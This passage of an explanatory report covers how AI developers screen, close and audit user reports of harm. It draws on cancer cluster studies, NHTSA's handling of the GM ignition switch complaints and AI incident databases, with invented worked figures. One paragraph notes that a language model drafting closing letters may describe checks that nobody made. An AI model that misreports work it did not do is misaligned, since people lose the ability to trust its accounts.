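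The wording of the letter has to depend on why the company closed the report. If the company could not find the conversation, it should say that it could not check the report and avoid the phrase "no evidence", which sounds like an accusation. If the conversation contradicts the report, the company should quote the chatbot's answer so the person can see the difference. If the report described an illness, the company should make clear that it judged its product, not whether the person was ill.

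The company should also publish totals so that outsiders can see how it uses its discretion. This table uses invented figures to account for the 1,000 weekly reports in the earlier example.

| What happened to the report | Reports | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated one that the company had already counted | 140 | Software |
| Too vague, so the company asked a question | 260 | Software |
| Added to the record of a known fault | 90 | One employee |
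| Closed because too few people had reported the problem | 310 | Software, using the minimum count |
| Closed because the conversation contradicted it | 40 | Two employees |
| Closed because nothing pointed to a fault | 60 | Committee |
| Sent on for investigation | 100 | Committee |

Three quarters of the 410 reports were closed because too few people had complained, and any of those complaints could be correct. If the company published only "410 reports closed", it would give the impression that 410 people had been mistaken. It should also publish how many closed reports it later reopened, how many people appealed, and how many of them won.

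Software can send acknowledgements, recount each group every week, alert staff when a closed group reaches the minimum, and notify everyone in the group when the company fixes the fault. A language model can draft the closing letters. An employee should still read the 100 letters a week that contradict someone's account or say no fault was found, which would take about 17 hours at ten minutes each. The model may describe a check that nobody made, so the list of checks in each letter should come directly from the case record.

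Little is publicly known about how developers answer individual reports of harm, and California's law doesn't require them to reply. Anthropic's published accounts of the faults in Claude and Claude Code come closest to a good closing letter, because the company gave causes and dates and admitted that users had been right. But the accounts were addressed to everyone, so a user could not have learned from them that their own complaint had a different cause. The curl team's willingness to reassess security reports it has dismissed is also worth copying.

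## Measuring what the screening misses and what it saves

A company can publish how many reports it closed and reopened without knowing how many it closed wrongly. It usually reopens a report because somebody wrote again, and many people give up after the first refusal. A missed case is a report that reviewers closed although it pointed to a real and preventable harm. If nobody writes again, it looks the same in the records as a false alarm. Somebody has to look for missed cases and work out what it would take to have fewer of them.

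### What 428 cancer investigations found

The best evidence on cancer clusters comes from *Cancer clusters in the USA* (Goodman, Naiman and colleagues, 2012). They looked for every public report of a state or federal investigation of a suspected residential cluster between January 1990 and September 2011, by searching journals and agency websites and contacting health departments. They excluded workplace clusters, infectious diseases, and inquiries that began with a known chemical hazard and no prior worry about cancer rates. They found 428 investigations in 38 states.

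The 428 investigations examined 567 suspected excesses, because one investigation can cover several cancers. About half of the suspected excesses were of "all cancers". Investigators confirmed 72 of the 567, or 13%. In most states, "confirmed" meant that the excess was statistically significant. Investigators linked three to a suspected exposure and found a clear cause for only one of those.

Health agencies have misquoted these figures. The Oregon Health Authority gives "72 (13%)" as a share of the 428 investigations, but 72 is 17% of 428. The National Cancer Institute's fact sheet mentions 576 investigations, apparently a typo for 567, the number of suspected excesses. It is easy to mistake the suspected excesses for investigations because the paper's own summary calls them "investigations".

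The only residential investigation in two decades to find a clear cause was in the area around Charleston, South Carolina, where cancer of the pleura, the lining of the lung, was four times as common as statewide rates predicted. Investigators traced the cluster to asbestos at the naval shipyard, where 12 of the 19 patients had worked. Doctors already knew that asbestos caused this cancer in shipyard workers.

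Some of the 72 excesses are probably due to chance. If none of the 567 had a local cause, about 14 would still be significantly high at the usual 95% level, and drawing boundaries around known cases probably adds more.

Goodman and colleagues use "investigation" broadly. Most of the state reports compared observed with expected cases, a step that current federal guidelines place in Phase 2, before any study of causes. The finding of one clear cause in 428 investigations therefore mostly reflects preliminary reviews, and full studies presumably succeed more often. The reports also cover the states unevenly. Illinois and Texas supplied 60% of them, most of New York's are not public, and several states settle inquiries by telephone or letter and publish nothing.

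Older counts are no more encouraging. CDC investigated 108 reported clusters between 1961 and 1982 and found no clear cause for any of them, although a separate investigation of Kaposi's sarcoma in the early 1980s did find a cause. Minnesota had looked into more than 500 disease clusters by 1990. Six led to full studies, and one of those, in a workplace, had an important public health result.

### Few causes, or weak methods?

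One explanation is that few suspected clusters have a local cause, so departments are right to stop early and save the money. Another is that local causes exist but the methods are too weak to find them. Goodman and colleagues blame the methods, and doubt that more money for the same methods would help, because states able to investigate in more depth were no more likely to reach firm conclusions. But there were only three links to an exposure in the whole country, so comparing states can show very little.

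The methods are weak partly because *statistical power*, the chance that a study will detect an effect that really exists, depends heavily on the number of cases. In the earlier example, a department that expected 12 cases in an area had an 82% chance of detecting a hazard that doubled everybody's risk.

But few hazards reach everybody. If a contaminated well served a quarter of those residents and doubled only their risk, total cases would rise by 25%, and the chance of detecting the increase would be about 12%. If the hazard reached everyone, but half moved away before falling ill and unexposed newcomers replaced them, the chance would be about 35%.

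Finding the cause takes even more cases. Suppose investigators compare 20 patients with 40 healthy residents. One in ten of the healthy residents drank from the suspect well, and drinking from it triples the odds of cancer. The study would have about a one in three chance of a statistically significant result. To raise that to 80%, the investigators would need about 70 patients and 140 healthy residents, but the town has only 20 patients.

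The record of 428 investigations fits both explanations, because investigators using a method that can't find causes will find none whether or not any exist. A health department could learn more by testing its own procedure. It could add simulated cases to real registry data, as though a hazard had doubled the risk in a few randomly chosen neighborhoods, and count how many of those neighborhoods its staff flag. The result would show how often staff would notice such a hazard, but not how many real hazards exist.

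Counting only the causes found also understates what investigations achieve, because a report can bring an unrelated hazard to light, as *Cancer Cluster Investigations* notes. *Health Tracking & Disease Clusters* (Dutzik and Baumann, 2002) describes how two mothers in Ohio found ten graduates of one high school with various cancers. Tests later found toxic contamination on the school's grounds, which had been an Army depot. The same paper reports that some states settled as many as 99% of inquiries during the first call. A department that does this will save a great deal of work but miss most discoveries like the one in Ohio.

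### Woburn and Toms River

The other two links that Goodman and colleagues counted both involve children. In the 1970s, Anne Anderson of Woburn, Massachusetts, whose son had leukemia, noticed that other children nearby had it too and suspected the water. Officials would not test it at one resident's request. In 1979 the state closed two of the city's wells after tests found industrial solvents in them. Investigators then counted 12 cases of childhood leukemia over about a decade, where they expected 5.3. The excess was among boys, and the first study found no significant difference in medical history or exposure between the sick children and healthy ones.

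A later study, published in 2002, estimated how much water from the two wells had reached each family. Mothers of children with leukemia had about eight times the odds of exposure during pregnancy, but the 95% interval ran from 0.7 to 95, so the data fit anything from slightly lower odds to much higher odds. The risk did rise significantly with the amount of exposure during pregnancy, but the researchers tested four overlapping periods, and chance alone would produce at least one such result up to 19% of the time. Exposure between birth and diagnosis showed no association with leukemia.

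In the mid-1990s, a nurse at a children's hospital in Philadelphia raised the alarm after noticing how many young cancer patients came from Toms River, New Jersey. The state's first count found more childhood cancer than expected, but most residents learned of this from a newspaper in 1996. Dutzik and Baumann say that out-of-date registry data set the investigation back. The state eventually confirmed significant excesses of leukemia and of brain and nervous system cancers among girls under five.

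New Jersey's study of causes, completed in 2003, looked at water and air pollution from nearby industrial sites. It found an association between some of these exposures before birth and leukemia in girls but not in boys, whereas the excess in Woburn had been among boys. Of the many ratios the investigators calculated for leukemia, some were significantly high, some were significantly low, and most were close to 1.0. By 2012 no study elsewhere had confirmed the findings from either town. The evidence that pollution caused some of these cancers is suggestive and may never get stronger, because neither town had enough cases.

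In both towns, though, the people who raised the alarm were right that there were too many cases. Woburn's ratio of observed to expected cases was 2.3, so a threshold as strict as Arkansas's current one, which is over 4, could have closed the inquiry. Protecting people also didn't depend on the studies, since the state closed the wells years before anyone linked them to leukemia.

### Complaints about cars

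The US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), screens far more reports than any health department. Its Office of Defects Investigation takes complaints from the public by web form, telephone and letter, and checks them for signs of defects that would justify a recall. *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, describes the screening process in 2014, when nearly 78,000 complaints arrived, or about 330 every working day.

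One employee read all the complaints and spent about half of each day on other duties, which left roughly 45 seconds per complaint. About 10% went on to eight advanced screeners, who could search for similar complaints, contact the owner or inspect a vehicle. If a screener saw a pattern, they wrote a proposal, and senior staff decided whether to open an investigation, which normally starts with a preliminary evaluation. In 2013, the office declined 32 of 56 proposals about light vehicles, and 18 of those refusals had no written justification.

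The auditors were investigating how this process had missed a faulty ignition switch in several General Motors cars. A knock from the driver's knee could turn the switch out of the "on" position, which shut down the engine and disabled the air bags. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, and by June 2015 its compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths.

Over the previous 11 years, the office had received 9,266 complaints about the recalled models. Many concerned other problems or were too vague to help, but some described the fault exactly. In 2003 the driver of a Saturn Ion reported that the engine had cut out three times after a knee touched the keys, and contractors filed the complaint under headlight switches. From 2013 until the recall, the first screener passed on 27 of 926 complaints about these cars, or 3%, less than a third of the usual share. Eleven of the 27 alleged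 that front air bags had failed to open, and the advanced screeners closed those 11, citing no trend or little hazard.

Reading the reports more carefully would not have been enough. In 2007 two employees reviewed a report in which a state trooper identified the switch as a possible reason the air bags had not opened in a fatal crash, and neither recorded the connection. That year a screener proposed an investigation, citing four deaths. The office declined it, partly because staff misunderstood when air bags should open, and partly because the complaint rate was similar to that of comparable cars. It assigned the screener to monitor the problem, but nobody took over when the screener left in 2008.

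The office's screening software also failed in 2012, when GM began sending most of its technical reports in a newer file format that the program could not read. Staff reviewed only one of 13 reports that might have concerned the switch, and did not notice the problem until after the recall. Any company that sorts reports automatically can guard against this by comparing the number received with the number read each day.

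A high success rate among investigations can mean that the screeners are skilled, or that they are passing on only the obvious cases. About 70% of the investigations the office opened in 2011 and 2012 led to recalls, but managers preferred cases that were likely to end in a recall, and some screeners had stopped proposing problems like those the office had already turned down.

A later audit, *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), covers the period after the office reorganized. In 2019 the office received 75,267 complaints, of which 32,482 (43%) needed further review. This may not be quite the same measure as the earlier 10%, but it suggests that the office relied much less on one person's first impression. The office opened 88 investigations of all kinds that year. Complaints had more effect than this count shows, because manufacturers often agreed to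 a recall before an investigation began.

The later stages did not keep up, which limits the benefit of passing more reports to investigators. The office grew from 54 staff in 2016 to 88 in 2021, but it opened only about 17 preliminary evaluations a year from 2018 to 2021, compared with 18 before that. The evaluations from 2018 and 2019 that the auditors sampled had been open for an average of 617 days, against a target of 120. The auditors also found that 41% of the records of possible defects had no priority score, including some about alleged fires and fuel leaks.

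Complaints have also led NHTSA to examine automated driving. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025) reports that the agency opened a preliminary evaluation of 2.88 million Teslas with "Full Self-Driving", a system that drives under the owner's supervision. The agency was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. With only about one report for every 50,000 cars, an agency that screened by complaint rate alone might well have closed them, even though a single car running a red light is a reason to look closer.

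People can also bypass the screeners by petitioning NHTSA to look for a defect. Federal law lets anyone do this, and the agency must decide within 120 days and publish its reasons if it refuses. On October 9, NHTSA (2026) opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed speed limits in school zones. The petition concerns about 1,000 vehicles and offers three links to videos as evidence, with no crashes. NHTSA received it on September 23, so a decision is due by January 21, 2027. The agency has missed this deadline before. The 2023 audit describes one petition that took 331 days to grant and another that took 695 days to deny. An AI regulator could adopt a similar petition process as a check on its own screeners, provided it has the staff to answer on time.

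### Harms that nobody reports

No screen can catch a harm that nobody reports. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six filters that a harm must pass before it appears in a public database of AI incidents:

- **Detection:** the harm occurs and somebody could notice it.
- **Attribution:** somebody recognizes it as a failure of AI.
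- **Recording:** somebody makes a record, and the record survives.
- **Disclosure and reporting:** the record reaches a person who reports it.
- **Capture:** the database picks up the report.
- **Scope:** the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

A complaint to a company has to pass much the same filters, with the company's reporting form in place of the database. The losses compound across the six filters. If 80% of harms pass each filter, 262 out of 1,000 get through all six, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 if only 30% pass each. Two equally common harms with these pass rates would therefore differ about 360-fold in how common they appear.

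Mengesha and colleagues expect the databases to capture sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking consumers, such as a shocking chatbot answer that spreads online. As an example of a harm the databases would probably miss, they describe a credit-scoring model that penalizes people in certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. Applicants see only their own refusals, so they can't tell that their neighbors were refused too, and the lender may replace the model before anyone notices the pattern.

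Whether a database records a harm can depend on a small number of people. The AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions when the paper was written, and 123 named contributors had sent 84% of them. A harm that interests none of those contributors is unlikely to appear in the database.

The paper also estimates that in 2025 chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about four million conversations with US users. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for that year. The estimate is probably much too high, because it applies failure rates from OpenAI's deliberately difficult test conversations to ordinary ones. Even if it is 100 times too high, the database would still have 12 entries for about 40,000 conversations.

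The paper recommends surveys and company data for harms that are too private or diffuse for people to report. A company could ask a random sample of users whether an answer had harmed them in the past three months, and whether they had told anyone. If 40 out of 2,000 said they had been harmed and two of the 40 had reported it, the reporting rate would be about 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 17%. That estimate is imprecise, but it would tell the company that most harmed users don't report, so a month with few reports wouldn't necessarily mean few people were harmed. People may also blame a chatbot for something it didn't cause, so staff should check a few of the 40 accounts.

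### One month of reports

An invented example shows how screening can miss real faults. Suppose a company receives 10,000 reports in a month, each about a different problem, and 100 of them point to a real fault that it could fix. Its screen passes 80% of those 100 and 5% of the other 9,900. The screen therefore misses 20 real faults and sends investigators 575 reports, of which 80 (14%) point to real faults and 495 are false alarms.

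Suppose also that screening a report takes six minutes and investigating one takes 20 hours. The month's work is then 1,000 hours of screening and 11,500 of investigation, a total of 12,500 hours, or about 78 full-time staff. Investigating every report would take 200,000 hours and 1,250 staff. The screen saves 94% of that work but misses 20 faults, and finding them would take more than 9,000 extra hours per fault.

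Nearly all the remaining work is investigation. If a language model read the reports without any staff time, it would save only 1,000 hours. If it also passed 10% of the false alarms instead of 5%, it would add 9,900 hours of investigation.

The results change a great deal with the assumptions:

| | Reports passed | Share real | Real faults missed | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 575 | 14% | 20 | 12,500 |
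| Strict screen (passes 50% of real, 1% of the rest) | 149 | 34% | 50 | 4,000 |
| Loose screen (passes 95% of real, 20% of the rest) | 2,075 | 5% | 5 | 42,500 |
| Original screen, but only 10 real faults | 508 | 2% | 2 | 11,200 |
| Original screen, but 1,000 real faults | 1,250 | 64% | 200 | 26,000 |

Investigators would prefer the strict screen because a third of the reports it sends them describe real faults, but it misses half of the faults. A company that judges its screeners by how many of their referrals succeed will push them toward the strict screen, much as NHTSA's managers did by favoring cases that would end in a recall.

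The last two rows use the same screen as the first. The share of referrals that are real faults ranges from 2% to 64% only because the number of real faults differs, so a month-to-month change in that share is weak evidence that the screeners have become better or worse.

The number of extra hours needed to find each additional fault is a better guide. Moving from the strict screen to the original one finds 30 more faults for about 8,500 hours, or about 280 hours each. Moving from the original to the loose one finds 15 more for 30,000 hours, or 2,000 hours each. Spending 2,000 hours to find a fault is much easier to justify when the fault is a fatal dose than when it is a wrong tax deadline. The company should therefore run a loose screen for reports of serious harm and a stricter one for everything else.

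### Auditing the closed reports

In a real month the company would not know that it had missed 20 faults. To find out, it has to recheck some of the closed reports more thoroughly. In the original example it closed 9,425 reports. If auditors pick 500 of these at random and spend two hours on each, the audit takes 1,000 hours and should find about one missed fault, though about a third of the time it will find none.

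An audit that finds no misses is therefore weak evidence that the screen works. If the audit covers 500 reports, there could still be as many as 55 misses among all 9,425, at the usual 95% confidence level, and the screen would then be catching only about 59% of real faults. The company should publish that upper limit alongside the audit result.

Choosing reports more carefully helps more than reading more of them. Suppose 1,000 of the closed reports either mention an injury or narrowly failed the criteria, and 15 of the 20 missed faults are in those reports.

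| Closed reports audited | Hours | Chance of finding at least one missed fault |
|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 1,000 | 66% |
| 1,300 at random | 2,600 | 95% |
| 400 of the 1,000 doubtful ones and 100 of the rest | 1,000 | More than 99% |

The third audit should find about six missed faults with the same effort as the first. The company still needs the 100 reports from the rest, because screeners who don't understand a fault won't mark reports of it as doubtful. To estimate the total number of missed faults, the company has to count each one found among the 400 as two and a half and each one found among the 100 as 84.

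Random audits give a more precise estimate as the months add up. After a year of checking 500 closed reports a month, auditors would have checked 6,000 of about 113,000. If they found 13 missed faults, they would estimate that the screen missed about 245 that year, with an interval of roughly 130 to 400. The screen would have caught 960 faults in that time, so the company could say that it catches between 71% and 88% of the real faults that people report.

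All of this assumes that the auditors can recognize a missed fault. At NHTSA, two people read the trooper's report and missed its meaning, and colleagues with the same mistaken idea of how air bags work would probably have missed it too. Auditors need evidence that the screeners didn't have, which they could get by writing to the user again, rerunning the conversation or asking an engineer from another team. Mixing in some reports that the screeners passed on for investigation, without saying which, also helps keep the auditors from assuming that every file is a false alarm.

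A company can also test the screen directly by rewording old reports of confirmed faults and mixing them in with incoming reports. If screeners pass 40 out of 50, the screen catches about 80% of such reports, with an interval of 67% to 89%, and the test takes five hours of screening. But these faults are already understood, so a screen could do well on them and still miss a new one, as NHTSA's did with the ignition switch.

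Finally, whenever a serious fault comes to light another way, such as through a lawsuit or an engineer's discovery, staff should search the closed reports for it. The inspector general's auditors did this with the GM complaints and learned the step at which each warning was dropped. For every missed report, staff should record the criterion used to close it, write to the person who sent it, and apply a corrected rule to the past few months of closed reports. If staff had closed reports of eight of the 13 faults in the year's audit because of the rule requiring five reports, the company would know to change that number first.
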